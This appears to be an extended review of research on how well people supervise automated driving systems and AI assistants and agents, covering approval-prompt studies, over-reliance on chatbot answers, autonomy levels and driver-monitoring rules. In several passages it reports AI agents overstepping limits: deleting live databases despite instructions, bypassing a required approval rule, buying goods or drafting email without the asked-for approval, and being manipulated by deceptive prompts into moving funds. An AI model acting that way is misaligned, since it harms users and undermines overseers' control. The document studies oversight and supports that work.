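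The change of method explains why the two rates rise together, but it does not show whether the interruptions catch the errors that matter. Each rate is an average over all sessions at a given level of experience, so some of the extra interruptions may come from sessions in which users still approved actions by hand. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input.

The people being compared probably differ in other ways too. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than most to let the agent run from the start. A better test would plant the same errors in the work of people who approve each action and people who don't, then count how many each group catches before any damage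 is done.

People also seem to supervise AI agents less as the work gets harder. Anthropic examined individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. It found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. The true shares are probably lower, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Two possible reasons for the drop are that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, and that the people who attempt such tasks are more experienced users.

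The agent often hands control back to the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. When the agent stops, the user doesn't have to notice that something is wrong. But the agent may also ask needless questions or carry on when it should have stopped.

### Approving almost everything

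Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of the agent's permission prompts. This could still be adequate supervision if harmful actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code submitted for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. People who use coding agents therefore don't simply approve everything out of habit. However, a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference doesn't only reflect how carefully users check. A plan also comes once, at a natural pause, and concerns the result the user wants, whereas prompts for single actions can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work. According to later data from Anthropic, people who use Claude Code spend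 an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Many users had chosen to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, about half the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These decisions about engagement also affect monitoring, because users no longer see prompts that might have drawn their attention to a dangerous command.

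To test how well people review approval prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did nothing. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, while an automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

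With so many testers, chance alone would move the human figure by only about two percentage points either way, but the figure may not describe ordinary users well. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may not have known which commands were out of place. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic was also using the figures to justify making the automated checker the default, so a poor result for human reviewers helped its case. An independent repeat of the test, with people working on their own projects, would be much stronger evidence.

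Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the fading attention that researchers found in people who monitor reliable machines. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The group that saw a late one may include more people who click without reading, since they probably get through more prompts.

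Even if the whole decline is real, fatigue cannot be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, since they approved about 83% of those that came early. They may have expected every command in a test environment to be safe, or failed to understand what the dangerous one did. A shorter session would help with fatigue but not with either of those problems.

Anthropic found some evidence of harm in real use when it re-examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the figure is a poor guide to how common such actions are overall. But it suggests that manual approval lets some of them through, whether users click "approve" or have a standing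 rule that approves actions for them. The software developer Simon Willison, who writes about AI tools, also accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely.

In other settings, too many requests make people accept less. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research on software that advises doctors, which found that a high volume of recommendations substantially reduced the number doctors accepted. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a similar problem in computer security, citing a 2023 industry figure that the average team received 4,484 alerts a day and could not act on 67% of them.

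The two patterns may have the same cause, since people with too much to review tend to choose whatever takes the least effort. A programmer waiting for an agent to continue does this by clicking "approve", and a busy doctor does it by dismissing the alert. Neither action requires reading anything, so an acceptance rate alone is poor evidence of how carefully people check.

### Adopting a wrong answer

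People using a chatbot usually supervise an answer rather than an action. Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, the deliberate use of a tool for part of a task, as when someone who understands a problem uses a calculator for the arithmetic.

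Their experiments used seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. An invented example is a notebook and a pen that cost €11 together, where the notebook costs €10 more than the pen and the question is how much the pen costs. Many people think of €1 first, but the answer is 50 cents.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, 238 of whom could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with one got 71.0% right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give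 the wrong one.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, but it includes questions on which people didn't consult the chatbot. If the chatbot had no effect on those questions, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the questions where people did consult it, which is a large effect for a mistake that a few seconds of arithmetic would reveal.

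Trusting the chatbot may have been reasonable. Chatbots usually get short puzzles right, and nobody had told the participants that this one would be wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave point out that deferring to a better system can be the best policy. The participants over-trusted this chatbot, but the same level of trust may have been appropriate for the ones they used at home.

People with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it. If the chatbot was right half the time, it raised overall accuracy by only about five percentage points, less than half the increase in confidence. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

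Trust ratings predicted behaviour here, unlike in the Army study of aviators. People who reported more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more and followed more of its wrong answers. However, they rated their trust after answering the questions, so a chatbot that seemed helpful could have raised their ratings. People who did better on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers.

In one of two further experiments, some people had only 30 seconds for each question. In the other, some people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. Everyone in both experiments could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed question.

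| Condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Questions correct without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 45.8% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% |
| Experiment 3, no pay for accuracy or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% |
| Experiment 3, with both | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% |

Pay and feedback together more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected, from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed slightly more of the right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. Feedback is probably rarer than pay in ordinary use, because someone who accepts a wrong answer may not find out for weeks, if at all.

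Even so, pay and feedback did not reduce the damage from wrong answers, measured against working alone. With pay and feedback, people got 64.2% of questions right without the chatbot and 45.5% when it was set to be wrong, a loss of almost 19 points. Without pay and feedback, the loss was about 12 points. The difference between these losses is uncertain because the figures for working alone come from a single question per person. The incentives seem to have made people better at the puzzles in general without protecting them from the chatbot's wrong answers.

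### Time pressure is not mental load

The 30-second limit did not make people rely more on the chatbot. People with the limit consulted it on 49.9% of questions, compared with 53.9% for people without one, and both groups followed about the same share of its wrong answers.

An analysis that pooled all three experiments did find more cognitive surrender under time pressure (p = .044), but the increase was small. When people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, the share of occasions on which they followed it rose by only about 4 points. The share on which they rejected its answer and got the question right fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%, while the share on which they rejected it but still got the question wrong rose by about 8 points. The time limit mainly made it harder to find the right answer after rejecting the wrong one.

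*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) also reports little effect of deadlines on reliance. In the study, 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right half the time. In one condition, they earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. The type of pressure significantly predicted their accuracy, but not how often they used good advice to correct a mistake or kept a right answer despite bad advice.

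*Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), a student thesis, found that neither "cognitive load" nor the source of the advice affected how often people followed advice in a game about trust. But the load came from time limits, which were always in the second half of the game, after people had had some practice. The thesis is therefore weak evidence about the effect of time limits and hardly any evidence about the effect of cognitive load.

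A time limit and a mental load are different constraints, and they could have opposite effects on reliance. A driver doing mental arithmetic has as long as ever to decide whether to use ACC, but less working memory to decide with. Someone with 30 seconds to solve a puzzle can give it their full attention, but may run out of time. A tight deadline could discourage people from using a chatbot, because typing a question and reading the reply takes time. Someone who is trying to remember a phone number but is in no hurry has time to ask, and may welcome an answer they don't have to work out.

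On longer tasks, time also affects how much people learn before they have to judge the result. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to play a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and write an essay explaining their decision. Some could use a chatbot with access to all the documents, either in the first third of the time, in the last third or throughout.

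Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for errors. The table shows the average scores.

| Time allowed | Chatbot early | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot late | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it late, but not significantly better than those who never had it. With 30 minutes, those who had it from the start scored lower than people who started alone, but none of the differences between individual groups was statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that the chatbot's effect depends on the time available, but weaker evidence that it makes essays worse when people have plenty of time.

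The results on recall and judgement are more relevant to monitoring. After 30 minutes, people who had used the chatbot throughout scored 2.03 out of 7 for recalling the documents' main ideas, while those without it scored 2.99. They were also worse at judging which documents were trustworthy, getting 34% right compared with 44%. The researchers found no misleading answers when they tested the chatbot, so this experiment doesn't show people accepting errors. But someone who remembers less of the material and judges its sources less accurately would be less able to spot an error. They might not realise this, because people's ratings of their own critical thinking were about the same across groups.

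Some researchers vary the difficulty of questions and treat it as mental load. In three experiments from 2021, *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* found that people relied more on an algorithm's advice as questions became harder. This can be sensible, because people are less likely to answer hard questions correctly on their own.

The same problem affects *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 34 people identified objects in blurred images with help from an AI system while scalp electrodes measured their mental workload. They relied on the system appropriately when workload was low, but accepted too many of its wrong answers when workload was high. The system was right about 80% of the images at every difficulty level the researchers set, so people who could barely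 make out an image had good reason to defer to it, even though this meant accepting more of its mistakes.

A larger trial may settle the question about difficulty but not the one about load, because participants have no second task to do at the same time. Cao (2026) registered the trial, *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations*, in August 2026 and plans to finish it in February 2027. The planned 600 or so participants in China and the United States will each do eight reasoning tasks, some easy and some hard, with an AI recommendation that may be right or wrong.

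Multitasking studies come closer to a busy driver's situation. In *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance* (Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2025), 30 people controlled simulated drones while an AI system issued alerts for one of their tasks. When the workload rose, people relied more on the system and checked fewer of its alerts, although many of the alerts were false. Reliance increased most when that task had low priority. This fits the 1993 flight simulation, but here too the extra work probably occupied people's eyes and hands as well as their minds.

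*Offloading under cognitive load* found in 2023 that people were willing to hand an algorithm part of a task that demanded a lot of attention. It didn't establish whether they would hand over more as the load increased. The Liège experiment tested this with ACC and found no sign that people used it more under higher load. A comparable test with an AI assistant would give people a string of digits to remember, keep the questions equally hard and set no deadline. It should record separately how often they consult the assistant and how many of its errors they catch, because load could affect one without the other.

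### Professionals

Most people in these experiments were solving unfamiliar problems for a small payment. The evidence is mixed on whether professionals supervise an assistant better, even though they know more about their work and have to answer for their mistakes.

Expertise does not seem to make people immune to bad advice. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, published in 2024, tested novices and experts on a personnel selection task. Incorrect advice led to worse decisions, and explaining the advice did not prevent this. Novices were somewhat more inclined to follow correct advice from a human than from an AI system, but more experienced participants were not.

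Professionals can, however, limit what they ask an assistant to do. Conklin and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues that followed analysts in a working security centre over time. The analysts used language models to make sense of events and gather context, but not to decide whether something was an attack. An error in background information can still mislead an analyst, but the analyst has a chance to catch it when making that decision.

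How closely professionals check an assistant's work may depend on whether they trust it more than themselves. In a survey of knowledge workers that Zhi and colleagues review, people with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking when using it, while people with more confidence in themselves reported more. Similarly, operators in the pasteurisation plant handed over control when they trusted the machine more than themselves. But the survey relied on workers' descriptions of their own thinking, which may be inaccurate. Participants in the essay experiment rated themselves about the same however well they had done.

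The evidence on programmers is ambiguous in the same way as the evidence on experienced Claude Code users. A 2025 paper by Sarkar, cited in Anthropic's February study, found that experienced developers are more likely to accept agent-written code. They may be better at giving instructions and recognising good code, or they may have stopped reading it closely. Acceptance rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

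Relying on an assistant may also make professionals worse at checking it. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues on the use of AI in endoscopy, where doctors examine the inside of the body with a camera. The study suggests that doctors who repeatedly defer to the AI can become less accurate without it. Bainbridge warned about this loss of skill, which would make the AI's misses harder to catch.

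## Does the comparison between cars and AI assistants hold?

Direct evidence about how people supervise AI assistants is recent, and much of it comes from a company that sells one. Warnings about careless users therefore lean heavily on older research into drivers, pilots and plant operators. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. People who supervise partial driving automation check it less than they should.
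2. The cause is the arrangement they work in, which combines a usually reliable controller, rare failures and little feedback when attention lapses. It is not something peculiar to driving.
3. AI assistants put their users in the same arrangement.

Therefore, users of AI assistants will check too little, and any safety that rests on their checking is weaker than it looks.

### Do drivers check too little?

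Many drivers look away from the road more with automation on, but a critic could say that they have sensibly adjusted to a car that needs less help. The Utah study and the insurance records are consistent with that view.

Even rare failures justify watching the road more than a driver absorbed in a phone does. But this argument doesn't apply to the drivers near Gothenburg who hit an obstacle while looking straight at it.

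A safer premise is that, in tests, a substantial minority of people supervising partial automation fail to stop a rare error, some because they aren't looking and others because they expect the system to deal with it. This also fits AI assistants better, because someone can read every line of an answer and still wrongly believe it.

### Is the cause peculiar to driving?

The best objection to the second premise comes from ACC. ACC is usually reliable and gives little feedback to a driver whose attention lapses, yet studies of ACC alone found only weak effects on attention. The effects were larger when the car also steered. If reliability and a lack of feedback were enough to reduce attention, ACC alone should have reduced it about as much as ACC with steering did.

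People also miss the failures of reliable automation in flight simulators and at air traffic control desks, so the cause can't be specific to driving. But the objection does show that the premise is incomplete, because drivers with ACC still have to look ahead to steer. Reliable automation seems to do the most harm when nothing else in the task makes the person look at what the machine is doing. A translator who reworks every sentence of a machine's draft has to read it closely, but a manager can forward a machine-written summary without checking it.

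Dekker and Hollnagel would probably object to extending the argument from cars to AI assistants, but the argument doesn't require the word "complacency". It relies only on the finding that people supervising automation miss failures they could have caught, which experimenters have measured in several settings.

### Do AI assistants share the arrangement?

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that they do. Endsley had earlier proposed an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to notice critical information and take over in time. The 2023 paper adds five ironies specific to AI:

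- AI is still not very intelligent.
- The more intelligent and adaptive it is, the less people understand it.
- The more capable it is, the worse people compensate for its shortcomings.
- The more intelligent it is, the harder its limits and biases are to see.
- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge how far to trust it.

The first irony described the systems of 2023 and is now out of date. The other four don't depend on it, and if their reasoning is right, they get worse as AI improves. For the third, Endsley cites a survey in which 46% of Tesla drivers believed that Autopilot improved their awareness of the situation, while 45% reported becoming more complacent, so people who supervise badly may not know it.

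Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using AI agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them. They also describe a risk that ordinary ACC doesn't pose. If developers count a user's approval as success when training the next version, tired users who approve anything fluent will teach the agent to produce fluent summaries that are easy to approve without checking. This feedback loop is a hypothesis that the researchers did not observe.

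Not every comparison with cars supports the argument. In *Deploying AI*, Cummings draws five lessons from self-driving cars for any algorithmic decision maker, one of which is that systems can fail in surprising ways. These lessons are mostly about the machine and the organisation that maintains it, rather than the person watching.

One objection to the third premise is that assistants are not reliable enough to make users complacent. If they often make visible mistakes, users should stay on guard, as people did in the 1993 flight simulation when the automation's reliability varied. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) provides some evidence for this, reporting that people became significantly less willing to grant an agent permissions after it made a mistake.

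However, many mistakes aren't visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect, such as ignoring refunds when adding up a customer's charges. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

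The participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). When they missed one, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the required check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look again, but in only 35 did this produce evidence that could have exposed the defect. In the billing program, for example, entering a charge and an equal refund would have produced such evidence, because the total should be zero.

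This result supports the conclusion in an unexpected way. Four of the six tasks began with faulty code, so the participants had no long run of successes to make them careless. They missed defects mainly because their checks couldn't reveal them or they misread the evidence. Relying on users to check can therefore be a weak safeguard even when they check a good deal.

People's caution after a visible failure may also fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the pattern is tentative and needs testing in a larger study.

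Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are improving too fast for users to keep up. The Python experiment gives the objection some support. After participants saw how their first-round solutions had actually performed, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. People can learn to check better when told what they missed, but ordinary users seldom get that feedback.

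### Three kinds of work

How well the third premise holds depends on what the assistant does.

A coding agent that runs commands is the AI assistant most similar to a car. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 publicly documented incidents. In one, a coding agent on a routine task deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. That is roughly four times the average takeover time with Level 2 automation, so a person who was watching and understood the command might have stopped it. But a driver is at least in the driver's seat, whereas one person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked.

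Coding agents also make errors that leave plenty of time for review. In another incident, an agent reversed an access check, so it let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 apps were released with the flaw. Testing the check with one authorised and one unauthorised user would have revealed it.

With a legal or medical draft, the user has time to change anything before sending it, but a case close to legal drafting suggests that this is not enough to ensure errors are caught. The consulting firm Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication.

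A hypothetical example shows why a lawyer might stop checking an assistant's citations. Suppose the assistant invents one citation in 100 and each brief contains 30, so about one brief in four has an invented citation. Checking all 30 takes an hour and a half, costs €150 and catches every invented citation, so it is worthwhile if filing one costs more than about €580. If the assistant becomes ten times as reliable, the threshold rises to about €5,100, which a court sanction and a lost client could easily exceed. But only about one brief in 34 now has an invented citation, and the lawyer may go months without finding one. Like the driver, the lawyer has to keep watching for errors that rarely appear, though without the time pressure.

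Travel booking fits the comparison worst. The traveller can check the dates and price before paying, can often cancel, and will discover most mistakes by the time they reach the airport. Those mistakes mostly cost money. In an interview in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley also regards low-risk uses as less of a problem.

A user can check a purchase in advance only if the assistant stops before paying. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs and found that it had bought a dozen for about $31. In another incident, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore their place, and the stranger had no opportunity to check what it was doing.

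### Which way the differences cut

| Difference | Driving automation | AI assistant | User's chance of stopping an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Seconds | Often hours, sometimes seconds | Usually higher |
| Pausing for review | Impossible at speed | Possible for drafts, plans and code that has not run | Higher |
| Hidden errors | The driver can often see the gap closing | A false citation looks like a real one | Lower |
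| Goal | Hold a speed, a gap and perhaps a lane | Whatever the user meant by the request | Lower |
| Explanations | Icons and tones | Fluent text | Lower, unless the text points to evidence |
| Changes to the system | Occasional updates | New versions within months | Lower if the user's knowledge is out of date |
| User's own skill | A licensed driver can steer and brake | The user may be unable to do the task | Lower |

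The strongest reason to doubt the comparison is that people using AI assistants usually have more time to react than drivers do. *AI and the ironies of automation* warns against equating settings that allow seconds with settings that allow hours, though it adds that people at work have to decide quickly under stress more often than one might think. Extra time also helps only if people use it. In the Python experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself.

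Errors are harder to define when goals are open-ended. A car that closes to within five metres of the one ahead at motorway speed is plainly too near, but an agent that buys the eggs may have interpreted the user's request as permission to do so. In 261 of the 695 incidents, an agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated, making this the most common of the 12 types of failure. The count covers only incidents that became public, so it does not show how often this happens.

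Endsley points out that a smoothly written answer removes the cues people normally use to judge information, such as its source or signs of conflicting data. A car's dashboard doesn't create this problem. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers while 77 people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Some of those who relied on it most had doubts and asked it follow-up questions but still accepted the error, which suggests that doubt is of little use if people resolve it by asking the same system.

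Rapid changes in an AI assistant can lead users to trust it too much or too little. Someone who learned its weaknesses last year may now check for errors it no longer makes and overlook new ones.

The user's skill at the task may matter most. In the Python experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups contained only six and seven people. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference. Driving research offers little evidence about supervisors who have never been able to do the task themselves, because the law requires drivers to have a licence.

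The comparison with cars is a poor guide to how quickly AI users must react, and it probably makes them seem more likely to recognise an error than they are.

Even so, weaker checking does not necessarily lead to more harm. Suppose an assistant's error rate falls by 90%, and its users respond by missing 80% of errors instead of 20%. The number of errors that get through still falls by 60%. Mitchell and colleagues discuss a stronger version of this objection, that well-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete, and reply that it assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated. Their reply is fair against a promise of near-perfect systems, but it does not address the example above, which assumes only a lower error rate. A better answer is that people may hand over more important work as errors become rarer, so that each remaining error does more harm.

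### Mental load

The argument above doesn't depend on the narrower claim that cognitive load causes over-trust. Load could also change reliance without changing trust. For example, a busy lawyer might distrust a draft and send it anyway.

For the decision to engage, the Liège experiment gives the claim no support, and there seems to be no comparable test with AI assistants.

If cognitive load affects how people use AI assistants, it most plausibly affects monitoring. Extra tasks made people miss failures in the flight simulation, and judging a contract or a program takes deliberate thought. One AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that when really busy they might not even realise they were accepting output mindlessly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely they monitored agents depended on time and fatigue as well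 as on risk and trust. But both studies rely here on people's own accounts, which mostly concern time and fatigue rather than cognitive load.

Cognitive load could also delay the decision to disengage. As with drivers, a delay seems most likely when nothing prompts the user to act. If an agent stops and waits, a user with a lot on their mind can finish what they are doing first.

### Which permissions are on, and what has already happened?

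Mode confusion carries over from cars to AI agents better than one might expect. A user needs to know what an agent may do without asking, and whether it has already done something or only proposed it. The confused Tesla drivers on English roads thought Autopilot was on when it was off. With an agent, the more dangerous mistake is to think a safeguard is on when it isn't.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes went ahead without asking. In one test it created an email draft, and when the researchers asked why, it replied that their request had implied permission. The only way they found to prevent this was to block the tool.

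A user who words a request in a certain way may switch off an approval step without knowing it, much as an ordinary input changed the mode of the airliner near Bangalore. An email draft is harmless, but a user who has seen the setting will reasonably expect it to apply to everything.

Permissions can also stay active after the user has forgotten granting them. In Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer, new sessions started without the old permissions, but an old session kept them if the user reopened it. ChatGPT asked for approval in its chat mode, but its agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking. Someone who used both modes could easily expect the same protection in each. These products change quickly, so the findings may be out of date. Michael and Roesner also tested the software rather than its users, so their results show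 how confusion could arise but not how common it is.

Some users assume that an instruction to an AI assistant works like a mode the system enforces. A company founder repeatedly told Replit's coding agent not to change anything, and it deleted the live database anyway. Wang and colleagues explain that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only one request among others, and the agent can still violate it. The founder expected the instruction to work like putting a car in park, but it was closer to asking the driver not to move.

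Users can also lose track of what an agent has done. Someone who asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone. Pending actions can be just as hard to see. An attacker who reached the dashboard of a trading agent used deceptive prompts to make it move funds, and nobody noticed the queued instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet. Only 38 of the 695 incidents involved this kind of limited visibility, but news reports rarely record what a user could see on the screen.

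### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

Scales of automation are older than self-driving cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels, each named after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
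|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves problems the agent can't, and signs off important actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off |

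Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice by the developer, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still consult its user before each step. They suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. An earlier scale by Morris and colleagues links autonomy to how general the AI system is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which describes both scales, notes a risk of over-reliance even at Level 1 of the Morris scale.

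These levels, like SAE's, describe the role a person is assigned, not what the person actually does. Feng and colleagues recognise that an approver may start rubber-stamping requests and become little more than an observer. The approver's position is also awkward. An approver can wait for a request, like a person in a Level 3 car, but if the agent fails to ask, the approver may have to answer for the result, like a Level 2 driver who was supposed to be watching all along.

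Choosing a lower level of autonomy doesn't remove the problem either. Wang and colleagues found all 12 types of failure in both their 453 low-autonomy incidents and their 242 high-autonomy incidents. Failures at low autonomy were more often wrong answers that a person then acted on, while those at high autonomy were more often actions that someone had to undo.

A required approval step can also fail. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live systems. In December 2025, its coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug with elevated access inherited from an engineer. Kiro bypassed the approval rule and deleted the environment it was working on to rebuild it, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

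## Designs that do not depend on constant vigilance

If people supervise automation badly, designers can either try to make them more attentive or arrange the work so that a lapse does less harm. Most safeguards in partially automated cars take the first approach.

### Watching the driver

Many of these cars have a camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes. When the driver looks away for too long, the car gives increasingly insistent warnings. If the driver ignores them, the car may slow down, and some cars then keep the automation off for the rest of the drive.

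IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) describes tests of 14 systems. Engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. In hands-free systems, the driver also held a foam block the size of a phone. A good system would not switch on in these conditions, or would give an alert if it was already running. None passed all these tests.

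The table shows how many systems earned each rating, based on the results in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*.

| Area | Main requirements for a good rating | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detects where the driver is looking and whether their hands are ready | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or a slowdown within 20 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
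| Emergency procedures | Slowdown within 35 seconds, call for help, lockout for the rest of the drive | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Lane changes | Driver starts or confirms each one | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Restarting after a stop | ACC waits for the driver after two minutes, or if the driver isn't looking at the road | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Shared steering | Lane centering stays on when the driver steers | 11 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
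| Safety features | Works only with seat belts fastened and emergency braking and lane departure prevention on | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Overall | | 0 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

Lexus Teammate was the only system with an acceptable overall rating. In its test, sound and light alerts began four seconds after the driver looked away, and the car began an emergency slowdown after 16 seconds. IIHS expected manufacturers to improve quickly, because each area had at least one system that did well and a software update could fix some of the faults.

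The ratings are rather old. They cover cars from the 2021 to 2024 model years, and the Tesla software predates the December 2023 recall. The list still contained the same 14 systems in January 2026, and IIHS announced no new safeguard ratings from May to October 2026.

The IIHS ratings also measure design rather than crashes, so they can't show how much a better safeguard helps. Ford's BlueCruise had one of the two best scores for driver monitoring and a good score for reminders, yet drivers were using it in both of the fatal Mustang Mach-E crashes of 2024. Two crashes are too few to compare systems, but a reminder can easily come too late, because at 110 km/h a car travels 306 metres in the ten seconds IIHS allows before the first full alert.

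Some safeguards can cause mode confusion. When the driver unfastened the seat belt, Volvo's Pilot Assist switched off without an alert, so a driver who missed the change could think the car was still steering.

Monitoring also gives attentive drivers false alarms, and drivers can learn to satisfy a reminder without paying attention, as the Tesla drivers did by nudging the wheel. A camera makes this harder because the driver at least has to face the road.

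### Rules for Level 2 cars

The most detailed rules are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which countries use when approving new car models. UNECE warns in it that a better system makes drivers more likely to trust it and supervise it less. The original version sets these limits for a driver who looks away at more than 10 km/h:

1. After five seconds at most, the car must ask the driver to look at the road.
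2. If the driver still doesn't look, the car must make the warning stronger within another three seconds, with a sound or a vibration.
3. Within five seconds of that, it must tell the driver to take back control.
4. If the driver remains disengaged, the car must begin its emergency response no later than ten seconds after the first stronger warning. UNECE expects it to come to a complete stop.

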